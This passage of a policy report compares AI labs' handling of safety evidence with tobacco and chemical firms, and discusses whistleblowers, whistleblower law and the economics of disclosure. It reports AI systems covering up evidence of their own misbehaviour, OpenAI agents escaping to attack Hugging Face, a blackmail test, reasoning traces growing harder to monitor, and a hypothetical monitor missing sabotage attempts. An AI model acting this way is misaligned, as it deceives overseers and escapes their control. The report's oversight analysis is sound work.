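Ezell and Bucknall classify the ways companies keep evidence from being taken into account. Of these, control over who sees a finding best fits this record. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, and OpenAI would not give a date for the leaked images. If Bonta is right, OpenAI also withheld details of many incidents from the state.

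There is much less evidence that labs have influenced research to avoid bad results. Anthropic turned down one outside test, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected. OpenAI's alleged failure to monitor its agents would have left it with less evidence of danger, though nobody has shown that it intended this. The tobacco companies, by contrast, agreed with each other not to do certain experiments.

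The labs also do not appear to have attacked METR's credibility. Anthropic said it broadly agreed with the November assessment. A company following the tobacco industry's example would have hired a critic to call the benchmarks unsound. That would have been easy, because METR's estimate depends heavily on the choice of method.

Whether Anthropic avoided acknowledging a finding is harder to judge. Its public statement in August left out the company's doubts about which side of the threshold it was on. DuPont's silence about the tap water was clearly worse, because its measurement was well over its guideline and people were drinking the water. But in both cases the company set the threshold, took the measurement and decided what to tell others.

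METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. Older industries did not have this problem, because a product like asbestos could not alter research records such as Gardner's slides. If a model deletes or falsifies a record, a lab could give regulators everything it has and still mislead them, and an investigator who later found the problem might wrongly blame the staff.

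### Whether the comparison holds

The comparison with tobacco fails most obviously on public denial. Philip Morris's chief executive was still claiming ignorance about smoking deaths in 1998. Amodei has volunteered an estimate of a one-in-four chance of disaster, and in 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Mowshowitz says people inside the labs had been "shouting from the rooftops" that their private information was alarming, so he could not see why anyone was surprised when METR, an outsider, assessed it and found it alarming too.

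The labs have also published results, such as those of the blackmail test, that a cigarette company's lawyers would have blocked. They sometimes have security reasons to withhold findings, which cigarette makers never had. Someone who knew only the tobacco archive and assumed the worst about every redaction would often be wrong.

Even so, a company can warn loudly about a general danger while saying little about a particular finding. In its case against OpenAI, California mainly accuses the company of doing this. Bonta notes that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he alleges that it gave the public false comfort about its own testing during that time. Hugging Face could have used a message in July telling it that OpenAI's agents had escaped, but it could do very little with a general warning about AI.

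General warnings also do less harm to a lab's business than they would have done to a cigarette maker's. A forecast that AI may become dangerously powerful can make the product sound impressive to investors, while a report that a recent test went badly wrong may delay a launch. A lab might even use its warnings as a legal defence. The tobacco companies eventually argued that everybody knew the risks of smoking, and a lab that has warned of catastrophe for years could make a similar argument to a jury with more justification.

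On present evidence, the labs look more like 3M in 1998 than like Philip Morris. That year, 3M sent EPA a notice that was true and important but left out its animal studies. Nothing publicly known about an AI lab is as bad as Johns-Manville's decision not to tell sick workers their diagnoses. But this is weak reassurance. Before the 1990s, the public had seen hardly any of Brown & Williamson's files, and would have found little in them as bad as Johns-Manville's decision either.

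Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence is harder to assess than a cigarette maker's would have been, because the redactions serve both safety and profit. Publishing methods that speed up AI research would make matters worse if that research is already moving dangerously fast, but withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both reasons and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

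One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask for the evidence in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report on 27 November. On 4 December the company declined to give the committee the unredacted version. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She called the difficulty of verifying METR's work "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

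That answer explains why Anthropic won't publish the material, but it is a much less convincing reason to withhold it from a committee that could read it privately. A leak is possible, and members of parliament are not trained to protect trade secrets. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

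## Insiders who spoke out, and the rules that protect them

A parliamentary committee that can't get an unredacted report can still question someone who has read it. Employees also know things that were never recorded, such as why a manager cancelled a study. Purdy said staff at 3M had instructions not to write down their thoughts, so a witness may be the only source for what people there privately feared.

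An insider sees only part of a company and may misunderstand even that. People who leave after a quarrel may exaggerate, and people who stay have careers to protect. Outsiders can usually check a document against other documents, but they often can't check a conversation. An insider's account is therefore most useful when it contains details that someone else could confirm.

### Wigand and Haugen

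Jeffrey Wigand ran research at Brown & Williamson until the company dismissed him in 1993. He had signed a confidentiality agreement. CBS interviewed him for *60 Minutes* in 1995 but held the interview back because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for encouraging him to break the agreement. That November, Wigand testified under oath in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco industry. The Wall Street Journal published his testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview the following week.

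Wigand said that the chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had lied when he told Congress that he believed nicotine was not addictive. He also said that Kendrick Wells, the lawyer who wrote the "deadwood" memo, had rewritten the minutes of a meeting where company scientists discussed a safer cigarette. The claim about the minutes is much easier to check, because other people attended the meeting and a court can compare two versions of a document, while nobody can prove what Sandefur believed. Merrell Williams had already leaked thousands of pages of company documents, so reporters and lawyers did not have to rely on Wigand's word alone.

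Brown & Williamson sued Wigand, and investigators compiled a 500-page dossier attacking his character. The Wall Street Journal examined the dossier and found little support for many of its serious accusations. Wigand became a schoolteacher, earning about a tenth of his old salary. The company dropped its lawsuit in 1997, when the industry was settling with the states.

Frances Haugen had a much easier time, largely because she took copies of internal documents. She had been a product manager at Facebook for less than two years when she left in 2021 with tens of thousands of pages. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. American law protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, but it would not have given her the same protection for reporting harm to teenagers,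 so her lawyers argued that Facebook had misled its investors.

Facebook replied that Haugen had managed nobody, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives and had not worked on the subjects she was discussing. Those objections would have been strong against an opinion, but the research she released didn't depend on her seniority. Her limited position did leave her less able than Wigand to explain why executives acted as they did. The company does not appear to have sued her.

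### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and said it would not take back former employees' shares.

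Kokotajlo had exposed an obstacle to reporting safety findings, and the exit papers Vox published supported his account. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents with the relevant clauses and his signature. The signature doesn't prove that he had read them closely. Still, the agreements are a good reason not to treat former employees' earlier silence as evidence that OpenAI had nothing to hide.

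That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. The signatories asked the companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed.

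The letter contained no specific safety finding, and several people signed it anonymously. It is therefore weak evidence about any model, but the reluctance of current staff to give their names fits the letter's complaint.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

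Coxon argued that both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work. Coxon said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. He had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, so his knowledge of Anthropic was probably limited. Some headlines wrongly imply that he was describing three years at Anthropic.

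He published no internal documents to support his warning, but his main claim was about what his colleagues believed, and some of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Another employee, Samuel Marks, also said that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction.

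Hubinger's reply is better evidence than the resignation. He is responsible for the work he described, gave his name, and criticised his employer's progress while still working there. His estimate of the danger is a personal judgement, but he should know whether a plan exists. His freedom to post this openly also counts in Anthropic's favour.

Congress reacted more broadly to Coxon's warning than to earlier ones from AI lab employees, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The Straits Times's *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the New York City Council's speaker asked him to appear at a hearing on 5 October. But a senior member of one congressional committee told Axios anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility. Unlike Haugen's critics, who could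 read the studies, lawmakers who doubted Coxon had no test result to examine.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

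OpenAI said the three safety researchers it dismissed had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (quoted in Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). It later called those policies "clear" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

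The three replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three different situations:

- Korbak dealt with METR during an investigation so unusual that OpenAI was still developing its policies for it. He said separately that OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR.
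- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says he discussed this work with board members and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

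The dispute over Korbak depends mostly on whether the rules were clear when he spoke to METR. OpenAI could help settle that by publishing the policy and its date, which should not reveal anything dangerous. Balesni's case is harder because he and OpenAI might honestly disagree about which details were sensitive. Wang's account does not involve outside evaluators, so if it is true, OpenAI did not dismiss all three simply for talking to METR. But an accident she reported herself doesn't fit well with a pattern of misconduct either.

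Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI for an explanation on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are a common security precaution, so they are not good evidence of guilt, but they may have erased the best evidence that the researchers did nothing wrong.

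The letter contains one important safety finding. It warns that the reasoning frontier models write out before they answer, which researchers often check for signs of misbehaviour, is becoming harder to monitor. Korbak had been investigating why this had happened in OpenAI's Astra models. The general finding was not a secret, since a colleague at OpenAI, quoted in the letter, had said publicly that this way of monitoring models was "trending in a negative direction".

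Two other OpenAI employees may have made a more damaging disclosure. The Democrats, citing the New York Times, wrote that the two had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The Democrats noted that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

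If this account is right, OpenAI's executives knew they were likely to miss the signs. That weakens the most innocent explanation of the attack, that the company simply missed them. The public knows of the account only from a newspaper and a letter from politicians, but it should be possible to check, because employees who warn executives usually do so by email or in a meeting that somebody remembers.

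Wang warned that employees who raise concerns or work closely with safety groups could be dismissed next. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, its other employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong, and may decide that it is safest to avoid outsiders altogether. OpenAI staff have still spoken out as a group. According to the letter, 394 of them signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", though joining hundreds of colleagues in a general appeal is much safer than reporting a particular finding alone.

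Several of OpenAI's dismissals have been disputed. In April 2024 it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Each case could have an innocent explanation, and outsiders have too little evidence to say whether OpenAI was punishing people for their warnings.

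### What studies of whistleblowing have found

Economists and accounting researchers have studied whistleblowing in larger samples, mostly in cases of fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed the largest share, 17%. Auditors exposed 10% and the SEC 7%, although finding fraud is much closer to their job.

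In 82% of the cases where the name of the employee who spoke out was known, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Some may have reported this in the hope of strengthening a legal claim, but the figure is high enough to make it easy to understand why an employee would stay silent.

Dyck and colleagues also found that financial rewards matter. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, they can often sue on the government's behalf over false bills and keep part of the money recovered. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. It is also much easier to reward someone for exposing a false bill than for reporting that a model might become dangerous, because the government can calculate what the bill cost.

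This study has the same blind spot as the document archives, because it leaves out any fraud that never came to light.

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Jaron Wilde, 2017) examines how companies behaved after an employee reported financial wrongdoing. It uses complaints to the US Labor Department from employees who said their companies had retaliated against them for reporting it. Compared with similar companies that had no such complaint, the accused companies became less likely to have accounting irregularities and less aggressive in avoiding tax. These changes lasted at least two years.

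That is encouraging, because it suggests a complaint can change a company's behaviour even if the employee never wins. But companies that attract complaints may have been behaving unusually badly at the time and might have improved anyway. The comparison group reduces this problem but can't remove it. Accounting also has auditors and detailed standards, so a company knows what it must fix. That is often less clear at a frontier AI lab.

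The best evidence on the cost of retaliation comes from Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos's *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), which compared American workplaces as states raised their unemployment benefits at different times. Higher benefits reduce the income workers lose if they are dismissed, so complaints should rise if fear of dismissal keeps people quiet. The study found that workers did make more workplace safety complaints to the federal regulator after benefits rose.

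This design is stronger than Wilde's because a state's benefit level does not depend on how any one company treats its staff. The study also concerns physical dangers rather than financial accounts. Unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an AI researcher who might lose $2 million of shares, but the same reasoning applies to the shares. A rule that stopped labs from taking back shares employees have already earned might encourage more people to speak than a promise of help in court several years later.

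### What the law protects

Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear whistleblower protections for AI in their 2025 report to California's governor, because insiders can reveal more than companies choose to publish. California passed such protections that year as part of SB 53, its law on frontier AI. The European Union already had a general whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Congress has considered a federal bill but not passed it.

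| Rule | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
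| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and some others | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and in some circumstances the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress | Employees and independent contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of federal law | People inside the company, regulators, the Justice Department or Congress |

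An invented case can test these rules. A researcher discovers that the system her lab uses to monitor its own AI agents misses a third of the sabotage attempts that testers plant. Her managers know this and keep using the system. Nobody has been hurt, and no law specifies how many attempts such a system must catch.

SB 53 might protect her if she works on safety. It covers only people whose job involves the risk of a critical safety incident, which state AI laws define as a serious event that a frontier developer must report. She would probably not qualify if she discovered the problem while working on pretraining, the early stage of model development that Coxon worked on. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,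 or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A bad monitoring system could lead to harm on that scale, but she might struggle to show how.

California's general whistleblower law covers far more workers, but protects them only if they reasonably believe the company has broken a law or regulation. Her best option may be a different part of SB 53, which bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the lab had told the public its monitoring was reliable, she could report that statement. Haugen did something similar when she reported Facebook for misleading investors.

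The EU directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a law as a breach, even if it isn't strictly unlawful, and lets workers report a reasonable suspicion. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. The researcher could argue that relying on a system known to miss a third of attacks violates this duty. The directive also lets people go public if an authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. But it isn't clear how much these rules would help someone who works in San Francisco and loses a job there.

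The proposed federal act fits her case best, because she would not have to identify any violation of law. Sayidali and colleagues note that its "substantial and specific" standard has protected US government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. But courts do consider how likely the harm is and how soon it might happen. A report that a monitoring system is failing now should do reasonably well on that test. Coxon's warning about the end of the decade might not, because he did not point to a specific failure.

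Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labour committee (U.S. Congress, 2025). Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored the House version, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). The legislation tracker PolicySoup's page on the bill still listed the Senate version as in committee more than a year later.

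In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July because they objected to the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). In mid-November lawmakers were still arguing over other parts of it (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026). The amendment's chances are therefore hard to judge. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

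None of the three measures would clearly have protected Korbak. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists a private evaluator such as METR among those workers can report to, and the EU directive generally expects workers to start with the company or an authority. An employee who works with METR depends on the lab's permission, and the lab may later say that he exceeded it. This gap is serious because METR's staff would probably understand a worrying test result better than a state attorney general's office would.

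SB 53 would help a covered employee who reported to the right person. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. To do that, it would have to give a court its specific reasons, which OpenAI has not given the public.

### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for reasons of safety and commercial secrecy, which also apply to what employees say in public. OpenAI also argued that its safety teams see internal information that requires deep trust. If those teams leak, managers may show them less, leaving fewer people able to notice a problem.

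The dismissed researchers' account provides some evidence that leaks can harm safety work. In September, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say the article undermined their attempt to get several companies to limit such designs. Companies negotiating over a sensitive technology need to trust each other, and a leak makes that harder.

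Employees can also be wrong. A researcher who sees one alarming result may not know that another team has already fixed the problem. This is mainly a reason to have someone competent check the report before it becomes public, and it doesn't justify stopping the employee from reporting.

The laws partly address the labs' concern by sending reports to people who can keep them confidential. Under SB 53, an employee can go to the attorney general without publishing anything. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response to a report. This resembles EPA's policy that chemical companies should tell employees whether they passed a warning on. The updates should make it harder for a manager to ignore a warning the way Fleet Farm's compliance staff did. But an internal channel is of limited use when the people who receive the report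 made the decision being reported.

A 2016 federal law on trade secrets also lets people disclose them in confidence to government officials or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The researcher with the failing monitoring system would again have to identify a law that her company might have broken. Congress could remove that condition for serious dangers and still require her to keep the secret from competitors and the press.

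Outside evaluators could fill part of the gap if they worked inside the labs. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them embedded access, and Altman said OpenAI would match this. An employee could then show a result to an evaluator who already had permission to see it, without secretly taking anything out of the lab. The evaluator could also check the result against the lab's records, which nobody could do for most of what Coxon wrote. California passed laws the same month on certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, so a future law could protect employees who report to a certified evaluator or registered auditor.

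This arrangement would work only if employees knew what they were allowed to say. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do so without revealing secrets, and if it then dismissed someone for breaking the rules, other people could at least read them.

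## Whether a duty to disclose makes companies look less

The main objection to disclosure rules is that they may discourage testing, because a company that must publish whatever its tests reveal can avoid publishing bad results by not testing. Whistleblowers could then have fewer known dangers to report, and the public could know less than it would have without the rule. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about buyers and courts.

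### A test that costs 5

Suppose a firm has a new product with a 20% chance of being dangerous. Buyers would pay 100 for it if they knew it was safe and nothing if they knew it was dangerous. A test that costs the firm 5 would show whether it is dangerous.

If the law requires the firm to publish any result, buyers who hear nothing conclude that it hasn't tested. They pay 80, because the product has an 80% chance of being worth 100. A firm that tests will sell the product for 100 in four cases out of five and for nothing in the fifth. The average price is still 80, but the test costs 5, so the firm makes 75 and would do better not to test.

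Now suppose the firm may keep its results to itself. Buyers expect a firm with good news to announce it, so they take silence as bad news and pay nothing. The firm now earns nothing if it doesn't test and still earns 75 on average if it does, so it tests. It announces a good result, and buyers infer a bad one from its silence, so they know more than they would under the disclosure rule.

This argument goes back to Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, which appeared in a journal the following year. Testing is free in their model. If it were free for the firm in the example, the firm would earn 80 under the disclosure rule whether or not it tested, so even a small cost would deter it from testing. The argument also assumes that buyers can't tell a firm that hasn't tested from one that is hiding a result. An honest firm would like to prove that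 it never tested, but that is very hard.

### Whether the test was worth running

In this example, society loses nothing when the firm doesn't test. The product is the same either way, buyers pay a fair price on average, and the test would have cost 5. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes this "mere foreknowledge" from information that can raise the value of what is sold. He concludes that sellers who may keep silent investigate too much, and that making them disclose is better. But a buyer, such as an oil company that surveys a farm before making an offer, would have little reason to pay for the survey if it had to tell the farmer about the oil.

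On Shavell's analysis, a drop in testing after a disclosure rule may simply be a saving. The choice is less clear in a later model, from Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). Consumers differ in how much they want the product, so a test result changes who buys it. Good results bring in people who benefit, and bad results keep away people who would have lost out. The firm pays for the whole test, but its customers get some of the benefit. In the simplest case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm that must disclose gains only half as much from a test as society does.

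Firms therefore tend to test too little, and letting them hide bad results is a crude way to make them test more. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall, but found no simple condition that determines which.

Buyers in their model know that some firms find testing too expensive, so they don't assume the worst when a firm is silent. Suppose that a safe product is worth 100 and a dangerous one nothing, and that 50 of 100 firms can't afford the test. The other 50 run it, 40 of them announce that their products are safe, and 10 keep quiet about a danger. Buyers see 60 silent firms, 40 of which have safe products, so they pay about 67. A firm that knows its product is dangerous therefore gets the same price as an honest firm that never tested, whose product is worth 80 on average.

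### Buyers who read nothing into silence

Real buyers often don't assume the worst when a company stays silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the conditions under which buyers infer bad news from silence. They have to notice that information is missing, understand what it would have meant and know how much quality varies across the market. Restaurants, for instance, seldom publicised their hygiene reports until regulators made them, which would have been a poor strategy if diners had taken silence as a sign of bad hygiene.

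Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the idea in a laboratory game where one player had information and could reveal it to another or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and the others weren't sceptical enough, according to Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*. The game was simpler than a real market, which should have made the missing information easier to notice.

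If buyers in the example infer nothing from silence, they pay 80 for any product without a published result. The firm still tests, because it can publish a good result and sell for 100, or hide a bad one and sell for 80. It makes 91 on average after paying for the test, while buyers pay an average of 96 for products worth 80. The freedom to stay silent does produce more testing, as the objection predicts, but the public doesn't get the bad results, which matter most.

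A disclosure rule that nobody enforces has the same result. Buyers trust the rule, take silence to mean "untested" and pay 80, while the firm tests and hides what it finds. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the government can at least sometimes discover whether a firm has a result, but EPA mostly could not do this with DuPont. In the example, hiding a bad result is worth 80 to the firm, so if it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, only a fine of more than 800 would deter it.

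But higher penalties don't always increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models a seller who must compensate buyers for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages or the chance of detection makes the seller disclose less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller says nothing. A fine that goes to the government shouldn't have this effect.

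Dranove and Jin also give one reason a whole industry might stay silent. If one firm's disclosure would make buyers warier of every firm's product, even the firm with the safest product may prefer to say nothing. They use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, even though some cigarettes may have been less harmful than others.

### Repairs and liability

In the original example, the firm can do nothing about a bad result and never has to pay for the harm its product does. Changing either assumption can reverse the firm's decision.

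| Rule and circumstances | Earnings without a test | Average earnings with a test | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must disclose | 80 | 75 | Doesn't test |
| May stay silent, and buyers assume the worst | 0 | 75 | Tests, and the truth comes out |
| May stay silent, and buyers assume nothing | 80 | 91 | Tests and hides bad results |
| Must disclose, but can repair a dangerous product for 30 | 80 | 89 | Tests and repairs |
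| Must disclose, and always pays for harm of 50 to outsiders | 70 | 75 | Tests |
| Must disclose, but pays for that harm only if a test has proved the danger | 80 | 75 | Doesn't test |

Being able to repair a dangerous product makes a large difference because the firm no longer has to write it off. The test gives the firm a one-in-five chance of saving a product worth 100, so the test is worth paying 5 for if the repair costs less than 75.

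Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that a firm that already suspects a danger behaves differently from one that doesn't. Suppose a firm thinks its product is 60% likely to be dangerous, but buyers can't tell it from any other untested firm. If it must disclose what it finds and can't repair the product, testing earns it 35 and not testing earns it 80. Even if it can repair the product for 30, testing earns only 77. The duty to disclose therefore discourages testing most in the firms with the most reason to test. This effect won't last if ordinary firms start testing, because buyers will then wonder why the suspicious firm hasn't and stop paying 80.

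Bar-Gill and Porat also find that when sellers can improve a product before the sale, the extra testing that comes with a right to silence becomes more valuable. So the possibility of repair doesn't settle the argument in favour of disclosure. As a compromise, they propose requiring the seller to reveal what it knows, but only after the sale. Bad news then can't lower the price, but the buyer can still act on it.

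Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, including harm it didn't look for. In the fifth row, an untested product has a one-in-five chance of doing 50 of harm to outsiders, so the firm expects to pay 10 and makes 70. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must always compensate its customers has no reason to care which disclosure rule applies, because customers who know they will be compensated don't mind the risk. Liability only for carelessness doesn't have this effect, because a careful firm pays nothing and the original problem returns.

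All this assumes that injured people can win their cases. If they can't prove that the product hurt them without a test that only the firm could have run, the last row of the table applies.

### How the law can reward ignorance

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner thinks that makers of toxic chemicals are usually in that last row. In American courts, an injured person has to prove that the product probably caused the injury, which requires scientific research. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it does none, the injured person often has no case. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance" in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997).

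A manufacturer that investigates may give plaintiffs evidence they lacked, which Wagner calls the "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a firm whose research was as good as anyone's at the time, but others don't, and plaintiffs often choose where to sue. A firm whose research falls slightly short of that standard can lose the protection and still have its own results used against it in court. Regulators may add to the penalty by demanding more tests from a firm that reports a problem. Wagner (2004) makes the same complaint about environmental law, which she says doesn't require firms to assess the harm they might do and burdens those that find some.

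Wagner reports that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research at all. She also cites a 1984 National Research Council survey, which found enough information for at least a partial health assessment of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, but only about 10% of chemicals outside the main regulatory programmes. Makers of drugs and pesticides have to test them before selling them.

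That comparison is probably the best evidence that a duty to test works, though it is imperfect because drugs and pesticides are meant to affect living things, so scientists would study them more closely anyway. A duty to disclose without a duty to test seems to have achieved much less. Manufacturers must send EPA any safety tests they have when they notify it of a new chemical, but only about 17% of those notices contained anything on long-term effects.

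The archives only partly fit Wagner's argument. DuPont, 3M and the asbestos companies did study their products, and Philip Morris's head of research warned that failing to do medical research could itself bring negligence claims. The tobacco companies' agreement not to do biological research at home fits better, as does the former Meta researcher's account of lawyers who thought it "risky" to know what a study would show. Wagner makes an exception for harms that appear at once or take a rare and distinctive form, because victims can prove those more easily.

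A duty to test has its own weakness, because somebody has to specify the test. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must check whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that courts should instead make firms investigate what they have chosen not to know. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", in which a court orders the defendant to produce the missing research. The Leach settlement over PFOA came close to this. DuPont paid for the scientific panel that linked the chemical to disease, but only after decades of exposure and a lawsuit.

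### What happened when the rules changed

We can't determine from the models how large any of these effects are. Three rule changes provide some evidence, though none was a controlled experiment.

In 2000 the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers declare before a trial what they will measure. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers all 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 later trials (8%).

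One explanation is that before registration, researchers could choose their main outcome after seeing the data. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure, so without registration more of them might have looked like successes. But registration coincided with other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an extra benefit.

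Large trials became more frequent, from about one a year before 2000 to nearly two a year afterwards. This is only weak evidence against the objection that a duty to disclose makes companies look less, because a public institute funded these trials and had no product to protect. Drug companies also keep running trials under disclosure rules, but they can't sell a new drug without trials.

Registration also prevents a firm from hiding a result by pretending it never ran the trial, because buyers know that a registered trial should have a result.

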